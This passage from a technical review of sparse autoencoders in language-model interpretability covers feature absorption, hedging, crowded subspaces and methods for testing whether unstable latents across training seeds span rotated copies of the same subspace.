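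which also falls all the way, but only to √2. The conclusion therefore holds, with a saving of 29% on joint inputs instead of 50%. In their experiment the parent fired on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so full absorption lowers the pair's total L1 penalty by about 10%.

Varying sizes make absorption partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's size vary around 1, an input with both sizes at 1 had codes of 1.27 for the child's latent and 0.22 for the parent's. The child's latent therefore supplied 0.78 of the parent feature, which puts its atom 38° from the child's true direction. When the parent's size fell to 0.75, the input lay outside the cone spanned by the two atoms, so the parent's latent switched off and left a small error. A larger range of sizes would leave the child's atom closer to its true direction but not exactly on it, because if the child never fires alone, a small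 tilt toward the parent's direction always reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. This fits Dorrell's result on nested pairs.

In another test, the child fired without its parent 5% of the time, but its atom was still tilted by about 18°. If this run used the same penalty weight as the main experiment, 3 × 10⁻⁵, the true atoms would have had a lower loss, because the error the tilt adds on inputs with only the child is several hundred times the penalty it saves. In that case, either the mixture was a local minimum or training had not finished.

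Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. The SAE allowed an average of two active latents per input, but an average of 2.14 of the data's twelve features were active. Absorption reduces the number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. With a high enough limit, absorption would lose this advantage. The child's atom could then lie anywhere from the diagonal outwards without raising the error, and training runs with different seeds could learn different directions for it.

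Neither the toy experiments nor the proof compares dictionaries trained from different seeds. The calculation suggests that under an L1 penalty or a tight budget, different seeds should produce the same absorbed atom, so a high match rate would not rule out absorption.

The same pattern appears in language models. In an SAE trained on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, one latent fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that token fired instead. The specific latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent fired about five times as strongly as the general one, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "starts with S" component from the atom eliminated the latent's effect on the model's spelling answer. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it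 in wider and sparser ones. Such a widespread effect suggests that the objective causes absorption, rather than chance in individual runs, but it doesn't show whether two seeds would absorb the same tokens.

### Too few latents

Absorption requires the parent and child features to each have a latent. If the child has none, part of the child feature enters the parent's atom, because this lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. Unlike absorption, hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower and can arise from any correlation between features.

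They trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the latent learned only the first feature, and the decoder bias, a fixed vector added to every reconstruction, learned the average of the second. When the second feature fired only with the first, on 20% of the first one's activations, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, close to the ratio of 0.24 in the leading principal direction of the inputs. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative component of the second feature. A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixture only when the features were positively correlated but also fired separately. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features, whether they were correlated or anti-correlated.

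Chanin and colleagues also plotted the loss for a parent and child as a single tied latent turned from one feature to the other. There was only one minimum, and it lay between the parent and the sum of the two features. Ignoring the small L1 penalty, it is 17° from the parent if the parent fires alone three times as often as with the child, and 40° if the proportions are reversed. With a single minimum, different seeds should reach the same mixture, although this experiment did not compare them either. (Chanin and colleagues did train ten seeds per setting for a different experiment, but reported only the spread of benchmark scores.)

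*Broken Latents* describes a case with more possible solutions, in which a tied SAE had five latents for twenty features of different strengths. When the features were independent, the SAE learned the five that contributed most to the error. When two of these, features 5 and 7, became children of a weaker feature without its own latent, each of their atoms included part of the parent and a negative part of the other child. When their parent was feature 6, the strongest feature, the SAE represented features 5, 6 and 7 with two latents and used the spare one for feature 3. Two atoms cannot span three dimensions, so a run that divided its latents differently would also find a different subspace.

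To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They then measured how far the old atoms moved within the subspace of the new ones, compared with a random subspace. The old atoms moved most in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but they still moved somewhat at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a new latent for CSS stylesheets in web pages took a component away from an existing latent for the "rel" attribute, which often links to such files.

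Hedging can make two runs disagree if they give latents to different features, because a parent's atom also mixes in child features that have no latent of their own. If a child has its own latent in only one run, the parent's atom is tilted only in the other. With one child, the tilt is at most 45°, so the cosine between the two parent atoms is at least 0.707 and they would just pass a threshold of 0.7. With two children that almost always accompany the parent, the cosine can fall to about 0.58, and the match fails even though both runs have a latent for the parent.

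## What happens when a subspace holds more features than dimensions?

Co-occurrence leaves the atoms' directions undetermined because the features rarely fire separately, but having more features than dimensions can do so even when the features usually fire separately. If 20 features lie in one plane, their combined contribution to an input is a single point in two dimensions, and a few atoms can reproduce every point regardless of which features produced it. Numbers without a named source come from direct calculation.

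### When a true atom saves a latent

Suppose three features in a plane have directions at 0°, 60° and 120° and varying positive sizes, and codes must be non-negative. The dictionary of true atoms reconstructs all inputs exactly. So does a dictionary with only two atoms in the plane, at −10° and 130°, because every combination of the three features lies between those two atoms.

| Features active in the plane | Latents needed with the true atoms | Latents needed with atoms at −10° and 130° |
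|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2 |
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 2 | 2 |

The true atoms reduce the number of latents needed only when exactly one feature is active. With three active features, the true dictionary still needs only two latents, because the input always lies between two neighbouring atoms. The true dictionary's sparsest code can also be wrong. If the features at 0° and 120° are both active with size 1, their sum equals the feature at 60°, so the sparsest code uses only the latent for 60°, even though that feature is absent.

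A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that codes with at most k active atoms are unique exactly when the spark exceeds 2k, which is the spark condition in the earlier theorems. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so three features in a plane limit the spark to at most 3, and uniqueness can then be guaranteed only for k = 1.

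A dictionary can have this problem and still have low reconstruction error, as the earlier example with four atoms in one plane showed. *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013) gives the extreme case, a dictionary that repeats one atom n times and so has n perfect one-latent codes for the same signal. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a result that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero error has a spark above 2k. Zero error on the data does not guarantee such a spark, since the three atoms above achieve zero error with k = 2 and a spark of 3. The result also relies on a round-trip condition, which requires the encoder to recover every possible k-sparse code from its reconstruction, not only the codes it uses.

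### Why the dimension must be small

A dictionary can be unambiguous even when it has more features than dimensions. Eighty random directions in 32 dimensions have a spark of 33, so codes with up to 16 active atoms are unique. A basis of 32 atoms could also reproduce every input, but it would typically need all 32 latents. Ambiguity arises when the number of latents available for a subspace reaches the subspace's dimension.

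Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a version of this for a single feature that varies over a region of a d-dimensional subspace. With at most k < d active atoms per input, reaching an error of ε on inputs of length t takes at least

C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

atoms, where C does not depend on ε. In a plane with one active atom, halving the error therefore doubles this bound. In ten dimensions with two active atoms, it multiplies the bound by 16. Once k reaches d, the requirement drops to d atoms with zero error, and any orthonormal basis of the subspace will do. (This assumes signed codes. Non-negative codes need at least d + 1 atoms to cover every direction.)

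The identifiability theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) makes two distinct assumptions, that features seldom occur together and that their directions are well separated. Twenty directions in a plane cannot meet the second assumption, because at least two of them must lie within 18° of each other, a cosine of 0.95 or more.

### A synthetic test with 20 features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model to check whether crowding is enough to make features unstable. Its dictionary has 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty have generic directions, and the other 20 lie in a shared plane. Each input is the sum of eight sampled features, all with coefficient 1. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on these inputs from several seeds.

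The generic features recurred in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions. The features crowded into the plane recurred with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions less well. The latents assigned to these crowded features nevertheless had a lower effective rank than those assigned to generic features, so they spread over fewer dimensions. Their subspaces also overlapped across seeds clearly more than the roughly 6% expected by chance for two random planes in 32 dimensions. The difference between generic and crowded features persisted when Gerasimov and colleagues changed the dimension of the shared subspace and the number of active features.

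The model does not impose co-occurrence. If the eight features active on each input are chosen uniformly without repeats, each feature is active on 8% of all inputs, but on only 7.1% of inputs where another given feature is active. When at least one of two given features is active, only one is active in 96% of cases. The experiment therefore supports crowding as a cause of instability, but does not test whether reliable co-occurrence also causes it.

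The supports here are as varied as possible, so they satisfy Garfinkle and Hillar's intersection condition. The dictionary fails the earlier theorems' requirement that atoms active together be linearly independent. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* states this requirement as near-orthogonality on observed supports, which three features in a plane always violate. Garfinkle and Hillar remark that some uniqueness can survive when a dictionary only partly meets their spark condition, which is consistent with the generic features being stable here.

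The table shows how often the loss is lower for the true atoms than for other atoms that cover the plane. It assumes that the SAE also keeps eight latents and that each generic feature uses one.

| Active features in the plane | Share of inputs | Places left for the plane | Do the true atoms lower the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0 | No |
| One | 34% | 1 | Yes |
| Two | 31% | 2 | No |
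| Three or more | 20% | 3 or more | No |

Even when one feature is active, the true atoms lower the error only slightly. Suppose a run places 20 atoms evenly around the plane without regard to the true directions. Every feature is within 9° of an atom, and the average squared error is 0.8% of the feature's squared length. With only five evenly spaced atoms, the average is 12%. Averaged over all inputs, the errors are about 0.03% and 0.5% of the total squared length of eight features of length one. Learning the 20 true directions therefore reduces an SAE's error very little, and using only a few latents for the plane adds little error.

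### Rotation within the plane is not the whole explanation

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute the low recurrence to each seed producing a different basis within the shared plane. However, at a threshold of 0.7, two atoms match if they are within 45.6° of each other, so four evenly spaced atoms in one run are enough to match every direction in the plane. Twenty randomly placed atoms would match 99.7% of directions on average. One would expect a match rate of 25% if the other run had a single random atom in the plane.

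If the synthetic test used the same threshold as the rest of the paper, most of the unstable latents probably do not lie in the plane. They may mix directions in the plane with generic features. Or a few latents in each run may cover the plane while the rest represent something else. For example, if five of the 20 latents recurred in every run and the other 15 never did, the average would also be 0.25. Either possibility could produce a subspace overlap above chance.

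The experiment shows that crowding is enough to cause instability, but it does not show that the unstable latents are rotated copies of one another. In larger subspaces, rotation alone can push cosines below the threshold, as in the earlier three-dimensional example, where no cosine exceeded 0.67.

### Recovering the features from the residual

The inputs still contain information about the individual features in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues show this using the residual, the part of an input that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose an input contains one feature from the plane, (0.8, 0.6), and the SAE represents it with the atom (1, 0) at an activation of 0.8. The SAE reconstructs the generic features correctly, but its reconstruction in the plane is (0.8, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0.6). Adding the latent's contribution back to the residual gives (0.8, 0.6), the true feature.

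Gerasimov and colleagues applied this correction to every input on which exactly one unstable latent was active. Because each feature always has coefficient 1, inputs with the same feature should give nearly the same corrected vector. They used k-means clustering to sort these vectors into as many clusters as the plane had features, then replaced the unstable atoms with the cluster centres. The new atoms were substantially closer to the true features, though recovery was only partial. The generic atoms hardly changed.

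The data therefore still contained usable information that the SAE had missed, but the method requires detailed knowledge of how the data were made. It needs the number of features in the plane and accurate reconstructions of the generic features. It also selects inputs by their active latents, which do not always correspond to one true feature. If an input contains two features from the plane but activates only one unstable latent, its corrected vector is the sum of both features.

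Language-model features also vary in size, so their corrected vectors would form rays rather than tight clusters. Because the plane has only two dimensions, inputs with two active features would fill whole regions of it, and only inputs with a single active feature would form lines that could reveal an atom. By contrast, Cohen and Gillis describe a case with four atoms in three dimensions and two active per input, where the inputs lie on planes and each atom can be found where two of these planes intersect.

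When Gerasimov and colleagues froze the replaced atoms and retrained the encoder, the SAE's explained variance did not increase either. This is unsurprising if the true directions reduce the total error by only a few hundredths of a percent. They present the procedure as a diagnostic for the synthetic model, not as a training method.

### Continuous concepts

A continuous concept is the extreme case of crowding, because it has infinitely many directions in a small subspace. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in some language models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to represent such a shape. In compact capture, the same small group of atoms spans the whole subspace and represents every value. In tiling, each atom responds to only part of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues call it shattering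 when the tiles barely overlap, and dilution when several redundant atoms cover each part.

When a subspace holds more features than dimensions, two runs can learn dictionaries that differ by more than a rotation. For example, one run might cover a circle with four atoms and another with 24. Both sets of atoms span the same plane, but a rotation can't change the number of atoms, and the latents also fire on different stretches of the circle.

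The L1 penalty favours larger sets of atoms. For a circle of radius 1 and n evenly spaced atoms, the lowest average L1 penalty for exact reconstruction with non-negative codes is tan(π/n)/(π/n), which is 1.27 for four atoms, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle and found the same pattern. SAEs with more latents divided the circle into smaller stretches, and the loss kept falling slightly until they had dozens of latents. If the data cover the circle evenly, the whole ring of atoms can rotate without changing the loss.

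Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, adding a suitable direction to an orthonormal basis lowers the L1 objective if λ is small enough. The penalty shrinks every coefficient by λ and leaves a residual of length λ√d. An atom along that residual reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. They optimise the codes separately for each input, and their proof does not cover TopK.

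A trained encoder may not find those codes. When Michaud and colleagues let the inputs' lengths vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling, and additional latents soon stopped helping. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent without a bias fires on half the circle, and narrowing that range requires a negative bias, which makes the range's width depend on the input's length. Real SAEs may therefore tile less than the optimal-code calculation predicts, but Michaud and colleagues leave open how much real SAEs tile.

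Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary can recover a compact representation when k atoms span the concept's k-dimensional subspace and every pair of atoms in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k = 2 and the limit is 1/3. Any three atoms in a plane include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 1/2, so the theorem allows only two atoms in the circle's plane. Non-negative codes need at least three atoms to cover a full circle around the origin. The theorem avoids this conflict because it uses an idealised procedure with signed codes instead of the SAE's encoder.

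One synthetic test mixed 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions, with four active on each input. As k rose from 3 to 25, TopK SAEs went from shattering to compact capture to dilution. Their reconstruction score was highest near k = 4, but groups of co-active latents were clearest when k was about 8 to 16. This higher range fits the geometry better because four shapes occupy 10.5 dimensions on average.

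Bhalla and colleagues then examined SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts such as age, temperature and colour, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of selected latents exceeded the dimension of the concept's subspace. They conclude that these SAEs dilute the concepts. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired every ten years, according to the last digit, and others carried information about the decade.

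Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries may differ between runs because several bases or tilings are equally valid. They compared SAEs with different architectures and found that the atoms aligned only weakly, but the codes aligned strongly on inputs from a given concept. Because the architectures differed, the comparison does not show how much the tilings would differ between two seeds of the same SAE.

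## How can a rotated basis be told apart from a different subspace or noise?

Finding out why some atoms have no close match in another run requires comparing whole groups of atoms and then checking whether one run's basis gives a lower loss. The number of atoms that do match is not enough to identify the cause, and it can be high even when there is a rotation. As before, numbers without a named source come from direct calculation.

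### What atom-by-atom matching misses

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) uses the threshold of 0.7 and takes the absolute value of each cosine, so an atom and its negative count as the same. Suppose one run learns two perpendicular atoms and another learns the same pair rotated by an angle θ in its plane. The best absolute match of each atom is then the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, which is never below 0.707, so a threshold of 0.7 never detects the rotation. Averaged over all angles, the best match is 0.90, and a threshold of 0.9 would leave 43% of randomly rotated atoms unmatched.

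In larger groups, the best match can be worse. The squared cosines between one atom and r perpendicular atoms that span the same subspace add up to 1, so the best match is at least 1/√r. Four dimensions allow a basis in which every atom reaches this limit of 0.5. Written in terms of the first run's atoms a₁ to a₄, it is

b₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, b₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, b₃ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, b₄ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2.

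The table shows how the chance of a missed match grows with the dimension of the subspace, for perpendicular atoms and a random rotation.

| Dimensions | Lowest best match that all atoms can have at once | Unmatched at 0.7, absolute cosine | Unmatched at 0.7, signed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 10% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 25% | 62% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 71% | 86% |

Gerasimov and colleagues use the signed cosine, which suits SAEs with non-negative codes because a latent cannot stand in for its negative. With it, even a rotation within a plane can leave atoms unmatched. The last column overstates how often this happens in such SAEs, since non-negative codes rule out rotations that leave the data outside the cone of the rotated atoms.

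The absolute and signed rules can give opposite results. Three atoms spaced 120° apart can represent any point in a plane with non-negative codes. If another run learns the same three atoms turned by 60°, each new atom is the exact negative of an old one. Every atom then has a perfect match under the absolute rule, but its best signed match is 0.5, which is below the threshold.

Other details of the matching rule affect the result to different degrees. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour matching with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features still overlapped by 98%. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, and in one setting 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run. Only 1.7% also passed the stricter rule that Paulo and Belrose used, which requires the encoder and decoder to agree on the partner.

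### A procedure for comparing groups

A comparison of groups can proceed in five steps.

1. Group the latents of one run by how they fire together.
2. Find the latents of the other run that fire on the same inputs as the group.
3. Compute the angles between the two groups' subspaces and their overlap.
4. Fit the rotation that best turns one set of atoms into the other.
5. Compare the results with those for random subspaces and for subspaces with similar activation variance.

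The first step cannot rely on the atoms' directions. Two perpendicular atoms have a cosine of zero whether their latents always fire together or never do. Bhalla and colleagues add that latents covering neighbouring parts of a curved concept need not have similar atoms either. They group latents with an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets made of many interacting spins. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active on an input and −1 if it is not. The model gives each on-off pattern a probability

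p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The fields hᵢ absorb how often each latent fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero exactly when they are independent given all the other latents.

Coupling has an advantage over plain correlation because it accounts for the other latents. Suppose a latent for Canada makes both a French latent and a hockey latent more likely to fire. The French and hockey latents are then correlated, but their coupling is zero if they are independent given whether the Canada latent is active.

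For two latents on their own, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln [P(both) · P(neither) / (P(only i) · P(only j))].

If each latent fires on 5% of inputs, the coupling J is 0 when they fire independently and about 2.7 at 98% co-occurrence. It is infinite when they always fire together, so the fit needs a penalty on large couplings to return a finite value for the groups that matter most here. A nested pair also has an infinite coupling, because one of its latents never fires alone. Distinguishing the two cases requires both conditional probabilities, P(i | j) and P(j | i).

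The exact likelihood for c latents requires summing over 2ᶜ patterns, so Bhalla and colleagues maximise a pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each latent from all the others. They then treat each absolute value |Jᵢⱼ| as the strength of the link between latents i and j, and split the resulting network into densely linked communities. Finally, they use principal component analysis to test whether each community's codes occupy only a few dimensions.

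The couplings' absolute values are needed because latents that exclude each other can belong to the same group. Of the three ways to represent a curved concept described earlier, compact capture gives mostly positive couplings within the group, shattering gives mostly negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. A rotated basis can also produce negative couplings. In the earlier example with sizes of +1 or −1, the two latents at 45° to the true axes never fired together, although the features always did.

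Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine SAE latents, three each for colours, days of the week and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three concepts most clearly, while the cosine between atoms and the correlation between activation sizes did not recover them. The test was small and used latents already chosen for their link to the concepts. It supports grouping latents by co-activation, but gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which is much simpler.

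The same method, applied to a whole SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, found communities for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, which the researchers had not looked for. They still call this grouping unreliable, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the communities. Diluted groups, which have mixed signs, are the hardest to recover. Errors in grouping, the first step, carry over into every later step.

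Bhalla and colleagues want to find latents that represent the same concept, so co-occurrence in the data is a nuisance for them. Latents for legal text and French, for example, would be strongly coupled if one rarely fired without the other, even though the concepts are different. This coupling is useful for studying rotational freedom, because such pairs are among the groups one wants to find.

### Comparing two subspaces

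To find a group's counterpart in another run, one can encode the same inputs with both SAEs and count how often two latents, one from each run, fire together. This method does not use the atoms. Choosing latents whose atoms lie close to the group's subspace would be circular, because the selection itself would raise the overlap.

Let the columns of Q_A and Q_B be perpendicular, unit-length vectors that span the two groups' subspaces, each of dimension r. The singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁ to θᵣ. The smallest of these is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and the rest follow in the same way among the directions perpendicular to those already used. The subspace overlap is

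(1/r) Σ cos² θᵢ.

The number of atoms can exceed the dimension r. For example, twenty atoms in a plane span only two dimensions, so one should set r by counting the large singular values of the matrix of atoms.

Suppose a group in 100 dimensions has four perpendicular atoms, a₁ to a₄. The table compares this group with four possible results from another run.

| Atoms in the other run | Best absolute match of each | Principal angles | Overlap |
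|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ to b₄, as above | 0.5 | all 0° | 1 |
| Each aᵢ tilted by 60° into its own new dimension | 0.5 | all 60° | 0.25 |
| a₁ and a₂ turned by 45° in their plane, plus two atoms outside the subspace | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0°, 0°, 90°, 90° | 0.5 |
| Four random directions | about 0.15 | about 70° to 88° | about 0.04 |

Matching atoms one by one cannot distinguish the first two results, although the first run has the same subspace and in the second most of each atom lies outside it. In the third result, the two rotated atoms pass an absolute threshold of 0.7 and so count as reproduced. An overlap of 0.5 could also come from four angles of 45°, so it is useful to report each angle alongside the average.

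The rotation or reflection R that best maps one group of atoms onto the other minimises ‖AR − B‖², where the columns of A and B are the atoms of the two groups. If AᵀB has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ. In the first row of the table, the columns of AR are exactly b₁ to b₄. If the subspaces coincide but the fit leaves a large error, one set of atoms is skewed relative to the other. If R only reorders the atoms or flips their signs, the two runs have learned the same basis.

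The codes provide a further check, because if the atoms differ by R, the second run's codes should equal Rᵀ times the first run's. An input with the code (5, 3, 2, 1) in the first run should have the code (5.5, 1.5, 2.5, 0.5) in the second. Both codes are non-negative and have the same Euclidean norm. Fitting R to the atoms doesn't use the encoders, so agreement between the codes is independent evidence that the two groups of latents serve the same function.

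### What overlap to expect by chance

Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by r/d on average. For r = 4 and d = 100, this baseline is 0.04, and only about 1% of random pairs exceed 0.08. The baseline is much higher for large subspaces, such as 0.52 for r = 400 in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations.

Gerasimov and colleagues apply a related measure to all the unstable atoms in an SAE at once. They project one run's unstable atoms, X, onto the r main directions of another run's unstable atoms and compute ‖PX‖²/‖X‖², where P is the projection. This tests whether the unstable atoms of a language-model SAE share a region across seeds. But the measure pools many groups, so a high value does not show that any particular group has kept its subspace while its atoms rotated.

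Random subspaces are also too weak a baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that 10 of 100 dimensions contain 90% of the variance, and that an atom's squared component along each dimension is, on average, proportional to the variance there. Two unrelated atoms then have an average squared cosine of 0.081, about eight times the value for random directions. Two groups of atoms could therefore overlap by much more than r/d just because both lie mostly in the high-variance directions.

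A stricter baseline uses groups of latents from the second run that are the same size as the first group and have similar firing rates and activation variances, but no particular link to it. If the counterpart is chosen as the best of many candidates, the baseline group must be chosen the same way. A true counterpart should overlap with the first group clearly more than the baseline groups do.

Low overlap between two runs can mean that the group was noise or that it was a set of real features the other run did not learn. More runs help distinguish these cases. If one run in five learns a group, the chance that 20 further runs all miss it is only about 1%, whereas the overlap for a group that depends entirely on the initial weights should never rise above the baseline. One can also add the group's atoms to the second dictionary, refit the codes and measure the error on new inputs. Real missing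 features should reduce the error more than an equal number of random directions with similar activation variance.

### Testing whether the loss is equal

Two runs can learn rotated bases of the same subspace even if one basis has a clearly lower loss, for example because one run got stuck at a worse solution. Suppose the group a₁ to a₄ has independent Gaussian sizes and signed codes. If all four features are active together, the bases a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄ have the same expected L1 penalty. If only three of the four, chosen at random, are active each time, the expected penalty is 15% higher for b₁ to b₄. The overlap is 1 in both cases, but there is rotational freedom only when all four features are active together.

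One test rotates a group's atoms inside a trained dictionary, keeps every other atom fixed and refits the codes. Without refitting, any rotation would seem to make the dictionary worse, because the encoder is tuned to the old atoms. The codes for the original dictionary need refitting too. A trained encoder rarely finds the best codes, so refitting can lower the loss even without a rotation. If only the rotated dictionary had refitted codes, that drop would hide part of any increase caused by the rotation.

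Under the two-feature formula, if each feature is active on 5% of inputs, a 30° rotation raises the pair's L1 penalty by 35% when they fire independently and by 0.7% at 98% co-occurrence. Chance differences on joint inputs could mask the smaller increase, but about 130,000 inputs are enough to bring it to three standard errors. The measurement should cover only inputs that activate the group, because such a small change would be undetectable in the average loss of a whole SAE. In a TopK SAE, the refitted codes must obey the same limit k, because extra active latents can offset the reconstruction error that a rotation adds.

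Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar test. They replaced the unstable atoms in their synthetic model and retrained the encoder, but this did not increase explained variance.

A second test measures the loss along a path between the bases learned in two runs with different seeds. It starts from the first run's dictionary and gradually rotates the group's atoms towards the second run's, refitting the codes at each step. If the loss stays flat, neither basis has a lower loss than the other. If it slopes steadily, one basis is better and the other run had not finished training. If it rises and then falls, the bases are separate minima.

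Comparing the L1 penalty only at the start and end of a rotation can be misleading. In the earlier example with correlations of +0.98 and −0.98, the penalties at 0° (the true axes) and 45° differ by only 1.5%, but between them the penalty first rises by about 5% and then falls.

Before the path is traced, the atoms of the two bases should be matched in order and sign as closely as possible. Otherwise, two bases with the same atoms in a different order appear to be 90° apart, and any solo activations create a barrier at 45°. In SAEs with non-negative codes, only the order can be changed. The path may be flat for only part of its length. In the earlier TopK example, a pair could turn by 18.4° before some inputs fell outside its cone.

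### Resampling in signal processing

Independent component analysis faced the same problem two decades earlier, because its algorithms return a full set of components whether or not the data determine them. *A resampling approach to estimate the stability of one-dimensional or multidimensional independent components* (Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues, 2002) addressed this by repeating the analysis on altered versions of the data and observing which components changed.

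An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, explains the steps. After one run of ICA, draw as many data points as the original set has, with replacement, so that some points occur several times and others not at all. Whiten this new sample and separate it again. Because the signals were already separated, the new solution is a rotation close to zero, which one can describe by an angle αᵢⱼ in the plane of each pair of components. After many repetitions, the uncertainty of component i is

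Uᵢ = maxⱼ Var(αᵢⱼ).

The individual variances contain more information than their maximum. Suppose α₁₂ varies widely while every angle between component 1 or 2 and any other component stays nearly constant. Then components 1 and 2 are individually unstable, but the plane they span is stable. If the plane has no preferred axes, α₁₂ is uniformly distributed between −45° and 45° once the components' order and signs are fixed, which gives a variance of about 0.21 square radians.

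Harmeling, Meinecke and Müller state this principle directly in *Analysing ICA Components by Injecting Noise* and test it with a related method. They replace about 15% of each component's energy with Gaussian noise, rather than resampling, then mix the components at random and separate them again. One of their data sets contained speech, music, a sine, a cosine, uniform noise and two channels of Gaussian noise. An algorithm that relies on non-Gaussian distributions recovered the speech, music and uniform noise individually, but it recovered the sine and cosine only as a plane, and the two Gaussian channels only as another. Both planes have round distributions, the first because the sine and cosine together trace a circle evenly.

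The result also depends on which statistics the algorithm uses. An algorithm that relies on correlations over time could not separate the uniform noise from the Gaussian noise, so these three channels formed one block. Meinecke and colleagues found a similar difference in brain recordings made while a subject heard alternating periods of music and silence. An algorithm based on higher-order statistics found no reliable component. One based on correlations over time found three, but a reliable component is not necessarily of interest, since one followed the music and the others were a slow drift and a measurement artefact.

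For sparse dictionaries, resampling the data shows whether the minimum moves when the data change slightly, while changing the seed shows whether training can end at different minima on the same data. If the loss is flat, the solution can move in both tests. A well-separated second minimum may appear only with new seeds, particularly if each resampled run starts from the previous solution.

An SAE also has more atoms than dimensions, so no single rotation relates two whole dictionaries, and the angles make sense only within groups. Repeated runs might help find these groups. According to *Distributional Convergence of Subspace Estimates in FastICA*, components in the same subspace can share a pattern of variation across resampled runs. Looking for such patterns requires training many dictionaries, which takes a lot of compute for language models but is possible, since Gerasimov and colleagues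 trained 96 SAEs for their main experiment.

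## Do unstable features in language-model dictionaries span the same subspaces?

In GPT-2, the SAE features that fail to recur from seed to seed lie in a broad region of activation space that looks much the same in every run. Rotational freedom requires more than this. Small groups of latents would have to keep their own subspace while their atoms turn within it, and the measurements so far do not test that directly. For the least reproducible features, some of the numbers even point the other way. (Where no source stands beside a number below, it comes from direct calculation.)

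### How often a feature recurs

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's activations at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, and saw a billion tokens of web text. All runs drew the same tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. To measure stability, the researchers take one run as the anchor and look for each of its atoms eᵢ in the other 95 dictionaries. The reappearance rate is the share of those runs that contain a close enough atom:

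p̂ᵢ = (1/95) Σₖ 1[maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7].

The bracket equals 1 if the best match in run k reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. With the 5% and 95% cut-offs, a feature is unstable if at most four of the 95 runs match it, and stable if at least 91 do.

By this measure, 9.8% of features were unstable and 52.2% stable, and the average recurrence rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues describe two separated groups with relatively few features in between. But 38% of the features lie between the two cut-offs, and the overall average implies that these recur in roughly 60 to 65% of runs.

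The shares vary by model and layer. The table gives them for SAEs with 16,384 latents.

| Model | Layer | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% |
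| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% |

The figures for GPT-2 at layer 7 differ from those of the main experiment, and the paper does not explain why. The difference may be partly due to fewer runs, since a related comparison of GPT-2's layers used 21 runs per layer.

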